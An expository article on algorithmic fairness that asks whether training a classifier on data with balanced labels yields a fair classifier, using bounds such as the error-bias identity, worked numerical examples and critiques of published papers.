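# Does Fair Training Data Give a Fair Classifier? Bounds, Assumptions and Counterexamples

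## What do "fair data" and "fair classifier" mean?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat social groups unequally and what to do about it. Much of the field concerns classifiers, programs that sort people into two classes such as "hire" and "reject". A learning algorithm fits the sorting rule to records of past cases. If past employers favoured men, a classifier fitted to their decisions will usually favour men too.

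A remedy can change the training data before training (pre-processing), change the learning algorithm (in-processing), or adjust the finished classifier's outputs (post-processing). Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications on such remedies in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, and 123 of them used pre-processing. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the main advantage of pre-processing is that it works with any kind of model, and the main drawback is that altering the data can destroy legitimate, useful patterns.

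The idea is that an ordinary classifier trained on data that has been made fair should be fair too. Because the data is a set of records and the classifier is a decision rule, "fair" needs a separate definition for each.

Every person in the data has features X (such as education or the job applied for), a sensitive attribute A (such as sex or race), and a label Y, the recorded outcome the classifier should predict. Y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. A positive label can be good or bad for the person, since it usually means "hired" in hiring data but often means "re-offended" in criminal justice data. The training set is a sample of people whose X, A and Y are all recorded. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) describes a classifier as a function from a person's attributes to a label, which its owner then applies to new people whose labels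 are not yet known. These new people are the deployment population. Repairing the training set does not change their records, which would have to be repaired separately.

Some classifiers receive A as an input and some do not. The second kind are attribute-blind.

### The label gap

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) uses a toy dataset of ten job applicants. The last column is a score, explained below.

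| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Hired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | yes | 98% |
| M | Native | University | Board | yes | 89% |
| M | Native | High school | Board | yes | 98% |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | yes | 69% |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | no | 30% |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | no | 2% |
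| F | Native | High school | Education | no | 40% |
| F | Native | None | Healthcare | yes | 76% |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | no | 2% |
| F | Native | High school | Board | yes | 93% |

Four of the five men got the job and two of the five women did. The label gap is the difference between those shares, 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. In symbols,

Δ′ = |P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0)|,

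where P(Y=1 | A=1) is the share of positive labels in group 1. With more than two groups, Δ′ is the largest difference between any pair. "Fair data", in the sense that matters here, means data with a label gap of zero, so that knowing a person's group gives no information about the label.

A second measure uses ratios. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, compare two probabilities p and q by |p/q − 1|. Applied to each group's positive rate and the overall positive rate, this gives

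Δ = max over groups a of |P(Y=1 | A=a) / P(Y=1) − 1|.

Six of the ten applicants got the job, so the overall rate is 0.6. The men's rate is a third higher than the overall rate and the women's rate is a third lower, so Δ is 1/3.

The two measures never disagree about whether a dataset is perfectly balanced, and Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, prove that each bounds the other up to a constant:

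Δ ≤ Δ′ / P(Y=1)  and  Δ′ ≤ 2 · P(Y=1) · Δ.

The overall rate is an average of the group rates, so it lies between the lowest and the highest, and no group's rate is further from it than the largest gap between two groups. Dividing by P(Y=1) gives the first inequality. For the second, the gap between two groups' rates is at most the sum of their distances from the overall rate, and each distance is at most P(Y=1) · Δ. For the ten applicants, the second bound equals the actual gap, 2 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4.

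The constants matter when positive labels are rare. Suppose two groups of equal size have positive rates of 1.5% and 0.5%. The label gap is only one percentage point, but Δ is 0.5 and one group gets the good outcome three times as often as the other.

### Scores, thresholds and the gaps in predictions

Most learning methods first estimate how likely a person is to have a positive label, then accept everyone whose estimate is above a threshold. The scores in the table are such estimates, produced by a simple statistical model called naive Bayes.

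The quantity being estimated is the score η, the actual probability of a positive label given what the classifier receives about a person. If 70% of people with a particular profile have positive labels, accepting them all is wrong for 30% of them and rejecting them all is wrong for 70%, so accepting makes fewer mistakes. Making the same comparison for every profile gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, which accepts anyone with a score above one half. No rule using the same information can be more accurate, but the classifier is optimal only for a given distribution. Changing the labels in the data changes the scores and may change the best classifier, which is how repairing the data is supposed to affect the classifier's decisions.

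A classifier's statistical parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people it accepts. It has the same form as the label gap, with the prediction Ŷ in place of the label. A gap of zero is also called demographic parity or independence.

The other two measures compare people who have the same label. The true positive rate is the share of people with positive labels who are accepted, and the equal opportunity gap is the difference in this rate between groups. The false positive rate is the share of people with negative labels who are accepted. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the between-group differences in these two rates. Both criteria come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which defines equalized odds as the prediction being independent of the sensitive attribute given the label. Some authors call this separation.

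Three thresholds on the ten applicants show how differently these measures behave:

| Accept scores above | Men accepted | Women accepted | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| 50% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 0 | 33 points |

At a threshold of 50%, the predictions match the hiring records exactly, so the equalized odds gap is zero and the statistical parity gap equals the label gap. Lowering the threshold to 35% selects one more woman, whom the employer had turned down. This halves the statistical parity gap but creates a gap in false positive rates.

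Hardt and colleagues object that statistical parity rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups' label rates differ, and that a firm could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match. Equalized odds has neither problem, but it treats the labels as correct. If the labels are a biased employer's decisions, a classifier that reproduces them perfectly, bias included, has an equalized odds gap of zero. Kamiran and Calders similarly concede that accuracy is a debatable goal when the labels come from a biased process. The right measure therefore depends on how far one trusts the labels Y. People who repair data mostly start by distrusting the labels, and they have usually aimed for statistical parity. Calmon and colleagues say that balanced error rates are less relevant to their work because it concerns the data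 and not the model.

### Ways of repairing the data

Deleting the column for sex or race often fails to make a classifier fair because other features carry the same information. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on US census data to predict high income and found a statistical parity gap between men and women of 16.48 points with the sex column and 16.65 points without it. Pre-processing methods therefore do more than delete that column.

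Relabelling changes some of the recorded outcomes. Kamiran and Calders relabel in pairs, changing one negative label in the disadvantaged group to positive and one positive label in the favoured group to negative. They choose the people whose scores are closest to the decision boundary. The number of pairs needed is the label gap times the two group sizes, divided by the total, which here is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The rejected woman with a score of 40% becomes "hired" and the hired man with a score of 69% becomes "rejected", which gives each sex three positive labels out of five.

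Reweighting makes some records count more than others during training, without changing any labels. Each combination of group and label gets a weight equal to the share of the data it would have if group and label were independent, divided by its actual share. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so hired women would make up 30% of the data if sex and hiring were independent. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, hired men 0.75, and the one rejected man gets 2. After weighting, 60% of each sex has the positive label.

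Resampling reaches the same proportions by duplicating some records and dropping others, which suits learning algorithms that cannot handle weights.

Feature repair changes X instead of Y. Hort and colleagues describe a well-known version that moves the groups' distributions of a feature closer together while keeping each person's rank within their group.

The least intuitive method, which comes from privacy research, adds noise to the recorded attribute. In randomized response, each person's recorded group stays correct with some fixed probability and flips otherwise. Suppose a quarter of the entries for sex flip in a large population with the same proportions as the ten applicants. The hiring rate is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 70% for people recorded as men and 50% for people recorded as women. The label gap falls from 40 points to 20, although nobody's features or outcome changed.

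Some methods combine these moves. Calmon and colleagues compute random changes to features and labels together, while limiting how far any single record can shift. They applied this to about 5,000 American criminal records, with groups defined by race and sex. Recorded re-offending originally ranged from 36.7% among white women to 59.3% among Black men. After the repair, it ranged from 36.7% to 40.4%, so the label gap fell from 22.6 points to 3.7.

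### The expectation

Hiring and loan decisions depend on a classifier's predictions, so a smaller label gap in the training data is of little use unless it makes those predictions fairer. Kamiran and Calders reason that if a classifier is trained on discrimination-free data, "it is likely that its predictions will ...". Zhang and colleagues call this the fundamental assumption of pre-processing methods, and in 2017 they complained that there was no theory of how likely this result was or how free of discrimination the predictions would be.

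The assumption has spread well beyond the people who first stated it. In *FairGAN*, Xu and colleagues (2018) generate artificial training data free of discrimination, though they treat fair classification on real data as a further goal that their method has to meet. Reweighting is now a standard function in the open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360. In *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023) write that it balances the data and so fosters fairness in the outputs of any algorithm trained on them. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) says that the same technique assigns fair weights, "which in turn improves the fairness of the trained classification model". *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) aims to train models on data "as if collected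 in a fair world".

Whether fair data produces a fair classifier matters more when the data is shared. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) consider an organisation that repairs a dataset once and gives it to many users. These users are expected to protect fairness "unwittingly", with models the organisation never sees. They have little reason to check whether those models are fair, so unfairness could go unnoticed.

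Calmon and colleagues give the clearest form of the argument for expecting fair data to produce a fair classifier. Suppose a model receives both X and A and reproduces the probability of a positive label for every combination of the two. Its average output over a group then equals that group's rate of positive labels. If the repaired data has equal rates across groups, the model's average outputs are equal too.

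The argument is sound, but it applies to a model that gives positive predictions in proportion to the scores. A classifier with a threshold of one half accepts everyone above it and nobody below, so two groups with the same average score can have different acceptance rates. The argument also requires the model to receive A, which many laws and many designers forbid. Calmon and colleagues point out that without A the equality fails in general, unless the repaired features already contain all the information A gives about the label.

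Both difficulties arise because the label gap depends only on Y and A, while a classifier's decisions depend on X and sometimes on A. Inferring one from the other therefore requires knowing or assuming how the features X relate to Y and A.

A simple example shows that the inference from fair data to a fair classifier can fail. After relabelling, three of the five men and three of the five women among the ten applicants have positive labels. An attribute-blind classifier is trained on these labels with job type as its only feature. All four applicants for board jobs have positive labels, compared with one of three in healthcare and one of three in education. The most accurate rule therefore accepts only the board applicants, who are three men and one woman. This gives a statistical parity gap of 40 points, as large as the gap in the original hiring records, even though the label gap is zero.

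## How far can the classifier's gap be from the gap in its labels?

The classifier that accepts only board applicants makes two mistakes on the ten relabelled records, rejecting two women who have positive labels. Its error rate among the five women is 40%, which matches its statistical parity gap of 40 points. They match because, once the labels are balanced, a gap in the predictions can only come from the classifier's mistakes.

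### The error-bias identity

Take any group of people and any classifier. The people it accepts are those it accepts correctly plus the false positives. The people with positive labels are those it accepts correctly plus the false negatives. Subtracting one from the other removes the people they have in common:

acceptance rate − positive-label rate = FP − FN.

FP and FN are the false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole group, not of the people with a particular label. A group's acceptance rate is therefore higher than its label rate exactly when the classifier wrongly accepts more members than it wrongly rejects.

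Writing this for two groups and subtracting again gives

gap in predictions = gap in labels + [(FP₁ − FN₁) − (FP₀ − FN₀)],

where both gaps are group 1's rate minus group 0's and can be negative. The term in square brackets is the error bias. Zhang and colleagues introduced the term and proved the identity by summing over every combination of features, though the counting argument above is enough.

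The identity holds for any features and any learning algorithm because it follows from counting alone. It requires counting the gaps and the errors on the same people with the same labels. If someone has relabelled the data, an "error" is a disagreement with the new label, even where the classifier agrees with the employer's original decision.

On the ten applicants' original records, lowering the threshold to 35% adds one false positive among the five women and no errors among the men. The error bias is then 0 − 20 = −20 points, which reduces the gap from 40 points to 20. Raising the threshold to 80% wrongly rejects one man and one woman. These two errors cancel, so the gap stays at 40 points even though the classifier is less accurate.

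### The sum of the two error rates

A group's error rate is FP + FN, and the difference FP − FN can never be larger in size than that sum. So each group's acceptance rate lies within one error rate of its label rate, and for two groups

|gap in predictions − gap in labels| ≤ error rate of group 1 + error rate of group 0.

If the repaired labels have the same positive rate in each group and a classifier disagrees with 2% of them in each group, its statistical parity gap is at most 4 percentage points, whatever the features are.

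The guarantee depends on each group's error rate, which can be high even when the overall error rate is low. If a minority makes up 5% of the data and the overall error rate is 4%, all the errors could fall on the minority, whose error rate would then be 80%. In general, the two groups' error rates add up to at most the overall error rate divided by the smaller group's share of the data. If the groups are the same size, this bound is twice the overall error rate.

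### An example with 200 people

An accurate classifier's gap can differ from the gap in its labels by the full amount allowed. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and the only feature is whether a person has a degree.

| | Group one: people | Group one: positive labels | Group two: people | Group two: positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 30 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| No degree | 70 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
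| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Half of each group has a positive label, so the label gap is zero. Across both groups, 80 of the 100 people with degrees have positive labels, as do 20 of the 100 without degrees. The most accurate rule accepts everyone with a degree and nobody else. It classifies 160 of the 200 people correctly, and it accepts 30% of group one and 70% of group two.

The classifier's mistakes in group one are all false negatives, made on the 20 people without degrees who have positive labels, and its mistakes in group two are all false positives, made on the 20 degree holders with negative labels. The error bias is (0 − 20) − (20 − 0) = −40 points. Each group has an error rate of 20%, so the bound allows a gap of up to 40 points, which is the gap in this example. Therefore, no tighter bound that uses only the error rates can be correct.

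Telling the classifier which group each person belongs to would not help. Degree holders score 100% in group one and 71% in group two, and people without degrees score 29% and 0%, so a threshold of one half still accepts the degree holders and rejects everyone else. The only fixed rules that use the degree alone and have no gap are accepting everyone and accepting no one, and both are wrong half the time.

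Researchers in image recognition use the same group-level quantity to measure what they call bias amplification. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) take each group's rate of positive predictions minus its rate of positive labels, and average this over groups and tasks. They set the sign of each difference according to whether the group and the label are positively associated in the data, so the average is positive when a model exaggerates an existing association. Balanced labels contain no association to exaggerate. For the 200 people, the two groups' terms are +20 and −20 points, so the average is zero even though the classifier's gap is 40 points. Anyone who uses this measure to check a repaired dataset therefore has to look at each group separately.

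### The same inequality as a limit on accuracy

The bound is better known in reverse, where it puts a number on Hardt and colleagues' objection that statistical parity rules out perfect prediction when label rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that

error rate of group 1 + error rate of group 0 ≥ label gap − statistical parity gap.

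Under exact statistical parity, the two error rates therefore add up to at least the label gap, and at least one group has an error rate of half the label gap or more. Zhao and Gordon show that the sum can equal the label gap. If everyone in one group has a positive label and nobody in the other does, the label gap is 100 points. Accepting everyone satisfies parity, with an error rate of 0% in the first group and 100% in the second. In a later journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) also construct the most accurate randomised classifier that satisfies parity, assuming the best unconstrained classifier for each group is known.

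When the label gap is zero, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the inequality rules nothing out. Repairing the data is attractive because a classifier can then match the labels perfectly and also be fair. But the inequality doesn't guarantee a fair classifier, and the one for the 200 people is as unfair as its errors permit.

In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the classifier's gap was much closer to the label gap than the bound requires. They used the Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, where a positive label means an income of at least $50,000. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have positive labels, a gap of 19.7 points. An ordinary neural network's error rates for the two sexes added up to 27.5%, so the bound allowed any statistical parity gap from zero to 47 points. The network's gap was 18.9 points, less than one point from the label gap, because nearly all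 the errors cancelled out.

They then penalized the network during training whenever a second network could work out a person's sex from the first network's internal features. At one setting of the penalty, the gap fell by almost 16 points to 3.2 points, while the sum of the error rates rose only from 27.5% to 29.5%. The gap could shrink this much with few extra errors because the network already made plenty of them, and the penalty mostly changed who they fell on and in which direction. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the gap, since the error rates limit the error bias but do not determine it.

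### When the label gap carries over exactly

In one case the errors always cancel. Calmon and colleagues' argument holds for a predictor that knows the score η(x, a) for every combination of features x and group a, and accepts each person with exactly that probability, so that a score of 70% gives a 70% chance. Each group's acceptance rate then equals its rate of positive labels:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = Σₓ P(X=x | A=a) · η(x, a) = P(Y=1 | A=a).

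So the gap in predictions equals the label gap, whatever the features look like. This follows from the identity because false positives and false negatives balance within every group. Among people with the same features and group, a share η(1 − η) have negative labels but draw positive predictions, and the same share have positive labels but draw negative ones.

For the 200 people, this predictor accepts all 30 degree holders in group one and, on average, 20 of the 70 people without degrees. In group two it accepts, on average, 50 of the 70 degree holders and nobody else. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, but the expected error rate rises from 20% to about 29%. In general, a person with score η gets the wrong decision with probability 2η(1 − η), which is never more than twice the error of the best fixed rule. Many people would also object to deciding loans or jobs by lottery, since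 two identical applicants can get different answers.

Suppose the predictor does not know the group and accepts each person at random, with a probability of 80% if they have a degree and 20% if they don't. It then accepts 38% of group one and 62% of group two. Randomising alone therefore cuts the gap from 40 points to 24, and the gap disappears if the predictor also knows the group.

Some ordinary classifiers behave rather like such a lottery, although nobody designed them to. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a neural network to tell animals from objects in small photographs, after labelling 30% of the cats as objects. They kept training until the network fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Since 70% of the cats were still labelled as animals, the most accurate response to new cats would be to classify them all as animals. But the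 network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects. Its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this pattern holds generally for classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. They expect that if a type of model can learn to recognise a category from the features, its predictions within that category will contain each label in about the same proportion as the true labels do. They found the pattern in neural networks, kernel methods and fully grown decision trees, and proved the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training record. One network identified the exact type of object in only 56.5% of its test photographs, but it called 20.9% of dogs terriers, close to the true share of 22.4%.

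The category could be a sensitive attribute, such as sex. Suppose a model of the same type could predict sex from the features with an error rate of ε. The conjecture then implies that, on average over training sets, the gap in predictions differs from the label gap by at most ε divided by the smaller group's share. With equal groups and an error rate of 2%, that is 4 percentage points. Surprisingly, this would support label repair for classifiers that can detect the attribute the repair was meant to address.

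This result depends on the classifier fitting its training labels and being able to tell the groups apart. The network lost the cat pattern when Nakkiran and Bansal stopped its training early, and a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs never had it. Neither condition holds for the 200 people. Some people with identical features have different labels, so no rule based on degrees can fit all the labels, and a degree is a weak clue to the group.

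### New people and sample size

The identity concerns people whose labels are known, but the classifier's owner will use it on new applicants. Even if they come from the same population as the training data, chance alone can make the gap among them different. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 adds a margin t for this. With probability at least 1 − δ(t),

|gap among new people| ≤ |label gap + error bias| + t,

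where the label gap and the error bias are those in the training data. It follows that neither balanced labels nor balanced errors are enough alone. The sum of the two has to be small.

The chance of failure, δ(t), depends on how many rules the learning algorithm could have chosen. If there are |H| possible rules, then

δ(t) = 4|H|² · exp(−n₁n₀t²/n),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of training records in the two groups and n is their total. If the number of rules is infinite, then

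δ(t) = 4 · [(2en₁)^d + (2en₀)^d] / d^d · exp(−n₁n₀t²/n),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three suitably placed points in a plane but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3.

The number of rules matters because the algorithm uses the data to pick one. For a rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. But an algorithm with millions of rules to choose from may pick one whose training gap is small by luck, so the guarantee has to cover every rule at once.

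Putting t = 0.05 into these formulas, with two equal groups and a 5% chance of failure, gives the following sample sizes:

| Rules the algorithm can choose from | Training records needed |
|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 7,000 |
| 1,000 rules | 29,000 |
| Linear rules on 2 features (d = 3) | 60,500 |
| Linear rules on 10 features (d = 11) | 198,000 |
| Linear rules on 100 features (d = 101) | 1.75 million |

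These numbers are large for a tolerance of 5 points, and unequal group sizes make them larger. If one group is 5% of the data, the first two rows grow more than fivefold. But the formulas cover the worst case, and they are not the tightest available. Adding the two groups' failure probabilities replaces the 4|H|² in Zhang and colleagues' formula with 4|H|, which lowers the second row to about 18,000. In their simulations, the average gaps in the training data and the population were within a point of each other with only 500 records.

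An easier way to check a classifier is to measure its gap on about 7,000 records that weren't used in training. This tests one fixed rule, so only the first row of the table applies. The check needs no labels, because a statistical parity gap depends only on predictions and groups.

Checking the gap on the training data is riskier, because a classifier that memorises balanced labels makes no errors there and so has a gap of zero, regardless of how it treats new people. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) derives upper limits on the difference between fairness in training and fairness in the population. It also notes that a small difference does not make a model fair, because a classifier can be equally unfair in training and in the population.

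More recent work replaces the count of possible rules with a measure of how strongly the trained model depends on its training sample. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) proves that the training gap reliably estimates the population gap if the information the model carries about its training records grows more slowly than the number of records and neither group's share of the population shrinks towards zero.

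*What You See is What You Get* (2022) studies models that behave the same on new data as in training in every respect, so a small disparity in training cannot become a large one later. One way to get such a model is to train it with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record.

### Are the two gaps independent?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) seem to contradict all this in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*. They agree that a perfect classifier has the same gap as its training labels, but hold that the two gaps are "independent" when the classifier is imperfect, and that a small error rate can produce a large gap.

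The paper's smallest example has two women and two men. One woman and one man have positive labels, so the label gap is zero. The woman with the positive label has a high performance rating, and the other three people have low ones. A classifier that accepts high performers accepts one of the two women and neither man, so the gap in predictions is 50 percentage points. The example is correct, and it obeys the bound because the classifier wrongly rejects one of the two men, an error rate of 50% for men and 0% for women.

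The proof of the general claim is weaker. In it, Liu and colleagues take a classifier that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, and give its gap as 100 points whatever the labels are. But by their own formula, the gap is the sum of the two groups' positive-label rates minus one, so it depends on the labels and is zero when half of each group has a positive label.

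A classifier that accepts everybody in the first group and nobody in the second would have made their point, because its gap is 100 points whatever the labels are. But with balanced labels, its two error rates add up to 100%. The example therefore shows only that a classifier can have any gap if it makes enough mistakes, which is much weaker than the claim that the classifier's gap is independent of the labels' gap.

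Liu and colleagues also trained five kinds of classifier on each of four datasets, after replacing the labels with ones meant to be nearly free of sex discrimination. The replacement worked better for some datasets than for others.

| Dataset | Label gap (points) | Classifiers' error rates | Gap in predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian census | 3.4 | 4% | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| US re-offending records | 9.7 | 6% to 9% | 9.5 to 10.9 |
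| Adult | 0.7 | 7% to 11% | 9.2 to 24.8 |
| German credit | 14.1 | 7% to 21% | 0 to 5.4 |

They interpret these results as evidence of independence, although they acknowledge that the classifiers hardly changed the gap in the Canadian and re-offending data. Those two rows are hard to reconcile with their conclusion. With error rates of 4% and roughly equal numbers of men and women, the classifiers could not have changed the gap in the Canadian data by more than about 8 points, and they changed it by about one.

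The Adult results support them better. The classifier with the largest gap there had an error rate of 11%, and its gap was 24 points larger than the label gap. If the error rate had been 11% for both sexes, the gap could have changed by at most 22 points, and only if every error about men went in one direction and every error about women went in the other. The errors must therefore have been heavily one-sided and more common for one sex.

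Liu and colleagues are right that a label gap of zero and a respectable overall accuracy do not determine how fair a classifier is, but they are wrong that the label gap is irrelevant. The label gap is the midpoint of the range of possible classifier gaps, and the groups' error rates determine the range's width.

Chance in training can affect where a classifier falls in that range. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of neural network five times each to predict from photographs of celebrities whether a person was young or had a big nose. The types kept the same accuracy ranking from run to run, but the differences between predicted and actual group rates varied so much that no type was reliably fairer than another. They also surveyed 48 recent fairness papers from major machine learning conferences and found that 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

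## Why can balanced labels still give an unbalanced classifier?

A classifier can accept very different shares of two groups that have the same label rate, even with unlimited data and perfectly accurate scores. Chance in training is therefore not the main reason a classifier's gap can differ from the label gap.

When the classifier knows each person's group, the label gap is the difference between the groups' average scores, while the statistical parity gap is the difference between the shares of people with scores above one half. Two groups with the same average score can have very different shares above one half.

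### An extreme case

In the following example, everyone in group one has the same score, while group two contains a few certain positives.

| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 51% for everyone | 100% for 2 people in 51, 49% for the other 49 |
| Label rate (average score) | 51% | 51% |
| Share accepted | 100% | 3.9% |
| Error rate | 49% | 47.1% |

The label gap is zero, since (2 × 100% + 49 × 49%) / 51 = 51%. The most accurate rule still has a statistical parity gap of 96 points. This gap equals the sum of the two error rates, which is the maximum possible under the bound in the previous section.

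A gap this large requires a label rate near one half. If 10% of each group have positive labels, the most accurate classifier accepts fewer than 20% of either group, because if 20% of a group had scores above one half, the group's average score would exceed its 10% label rate. In general, when two groups have the same label rate, the most accurate classifier's gap is at most twice the share of the rarer label.

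The gap also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 52% shrinks the gap from 96 points to about 4, because the classifier then accepts nobody in group one and 3.9% of group two. Lowering it to 48% removes the gap, because the classifier then accepts everyone. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) treats the gap in average scores and the gap after thresholding as separate quantities for this reason. Small errors in estimated scores barely change an average, but they can flip decisions near the threshold, so the gap after thresholding can be estimated reliably only if few people have scores near the threshold.

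### Differences in how informative the features are

Less extreme differences in the spread of scores also produce gaps. If a group's scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation s, the share above a threshold t is

Φ((μ − t) / s),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, use this formula to study how errors in assessment change who gets selected. For two groups with an average score of 60%, a threshold of one half accepts about 84% of the group with a standard deviation of 10 points and 69% of the group with a standard deviation of 20. If both averages are 40%, the order reverses, with 16% and 31% accepted.

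Scores spread out more when the features are more informative. Useless features give everyone in a group the group's average score, as in group one above, and perfect features give everyone a score of 0% or 100%. If the features predict the label better for one group than for another, the groups' scores will have different spreads even when the labels are balanced.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculate the effect for a single population. In their model, the features follow bell curves with different averages for people with positive and negative labels. Let p be the share of positive labels and D the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations. The most accurate classifier accepts a share

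1 − (1 − p) · Φ(β + D/2) − p · Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D.

If 75% of people in each of two groups have positive labels, but D is 2 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the formula gives acceptance rates of 79% and 99%, a gap of 20 points. The classifier has so little information about the second group that it gives nearly everyone the more common label. In four public datasets, Leino and colleagues found that a simple classifier predicted the more common label 2 to 12 points more often than it occurred. Because the most accurate classifier shows this effect, any correction reduces accuracy.

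In this model, the effect disappears when the label rate is exactly 50%, whatever the value of D. This result depends on the bell curves being symmetric. In the earlier example with degrees, both label rates were 50%, but the gap was still 40 points.

When fewer than half of the labels are positive, the group with less informative features gets fewer positive predictions. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) reports a similar result for choosing fewer than half of all candidates, if the decision-maker allows for noise by moving uncertain estimates towards the group average. An accurate score also moves uncertain estimates towards that average. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) finds the opposite for decision-makers who use raw estimates. Noise widens the spread of raw estimates, so the group with the more precise estimates can end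 up under-represented.

A classifier trained on balanced labels can still be unbalanced if its features are less informative about one group. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) models a university that fully corrects for features that systematically undervalue one group, such as weaker recommendation letters. If that group's features are also less informative, the university still cannot identify the group's best applicants as reliably as the other group's. Balancing the labels is a similar correction, since it equalises the average scores without making the features equally informative.

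### The margin complement

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, study what thresholding adds to a disparity and trace its causes. In their opening example, a company has hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants, and knows nothing else about them. A classifier trained on these records accepts every man and no woman, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

They define a person's margin complement as the decision minus the score:

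M = 1 − S if the classifier accepts the person, and M = −S if it rejects them.

Each man's margin complement is 49 points and each woman's is −49. The gap in decisions is the gap in average scores plus the gap in average margin complements, which here is 2 + 98 = 100 points. If the scores are exact and take group membership into account, a group's average margin complement equals its false positives minus its false negatives, and the gap in average margin complements is the error bias from the previous section.

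Plecko and Bareinboim newly break down the gap in decisions by causal pathway. A sensitive attribute can affect a decision directly, or indirectly through something it influences, such as education. It can also be associated with the decision through a confounder, such as age, that the attribute does not cause. They prove that the gap is the sum of these three effects, each with one part from the score and another from the margin complement, which comes from thresholding. Under their causal assumptions, the part from the score equals the attribute's effect on the real outcome along the same pathway.

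This matters for balanced data because opposing effects can cancel out and leave a label gap of zero. The numbers below are adapted from an example in which the company also knows who has a doctorate.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have a doctorate | 70% | 50% |
| Score with a doctorate | 60% | 70% |
| Score without a doctorate | 10% | 20% |
| Label rate | 45% | 45% |
| Share accepted | 70% | 50% |

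In the labels, men have a direct advantage of 10 points, and women gain 10 points from having more doctorates. The classifier accepts everyone with a doctorate and nobody else. This removes the men's direct advantage and doubles the effect of the doctorates to 20 points, so the two effects no longer cancel. Plecko and Bareinboim calculate that thresholding enlarges both effects, which is right for a qualification measured on a continuous scale but not for a binary one such as a doctorate.

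They applied the method to three real datasets, none of which had balanced labels:

- For intensive-care patients in Boston, the classifier selected the half with the highest predicted risk of death or a long stay. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely to receive acute care than white patients, and thresholding added to it. The other two pathways worked in the opposite direction.
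- In criminal records from Broward County, Florida, race had no statistically significant direct effect on re-offending, but it did have one on a commercial risk score. Thresholding had a pronounced effect along all three pathways.
- In US census data from 2018, being male had a direct positive effect on having an above-median salary, and thresholding the predictions increased it.

These results assume a causal diagram with no hidden common causes along several of its pathways. If the diagram is wrong, the breakdown by pathway can be wrong too, but the total gap still divides into scores and margin complements.

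The breakdown also bears on American discrimination law, which lets employers justify some disparities as a business necessity. Plecko and Bareinboim propose a weak version of business necessity, which would allow a disparity that already exists in real outcomes but not any disparity added by thresholding, and a strong version, which would allow both.

### When the classifier does not know the group

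Even the average scores of an attribute-blind classifier can differ between groups with equal label rates. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the only feature is an exam mark. To balance the labels, someone gives a positive label to the half of each sex with the higher marks.

| Exam mark | Share of women | Share of men | Women's label | Men's label | Attribute-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
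| Low | 50% | 0% | negative | – | 0% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | positive | negative | 50% |
| High | 0% | 50% | – | positive | 100% |

A classifier that uses both sex and mark can reproduce the labels perfectly and accept half of each group. One that uses only the mark gives women an average score of 25% and men 75%. Its statistical parity gap is 50 points whether it accepts or rejects everyone with a middle mark.

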